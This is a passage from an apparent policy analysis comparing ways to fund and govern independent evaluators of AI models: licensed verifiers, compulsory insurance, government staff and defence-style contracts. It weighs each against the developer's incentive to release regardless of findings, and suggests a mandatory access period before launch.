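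| Competing verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, for certification; perhaps government too | Licensing agency | The public; the verifier if it loses its licence | Remains |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, before it sets or renews the premium | Insurer, through its losses | Insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer or victims | Removed towards the developer; the insurer wants accuracy |
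| Government staff | The law | Taxpayers, through a yearly budget | Legislature and public auditors | The public | Removed, but access and budgets can still be at risk |
| Assurance levels 1 and 2 | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, whatever the result | An oversight body, if one exists | The public | Reduced by spreading income over more clients |
| Defence-style contracts | Government or clearinghouse | The buyer, for allowable costs plus a fixed fee | A third firm, on a random sample | The public; the evaluator if it loses future work | Removed towards the developer, if access is guaranteed |

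A clearinghouse, licensed verifiers, public testers, assurance levels and better contracts would all leave the developer with just as much reason to release its model. The developer in the earlier example still loses $280 million from a month's delay, whoever pays the evaluator. An honest report gives other people the information they need to stop the release, but someone has to have the power to stop it and use that power, as the regulator did in Gujarat.

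Of these designs, only insurance makes a release more expensive when the evaluator finds a fault, and only to the extent that the policy covers the harm. Under the other designs, the government would need the power to suspend a model, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, or the courts would have to make the developer pay for enough of the harm.

A developer that cannot choose or dismiss its evaluator may still try to protect its release date in other ways, such as handing over the model only a few days before launch. The contract or the law could forbid release until an agreed number of weeks after the evaluator receives full access, so that late access would delay the release.
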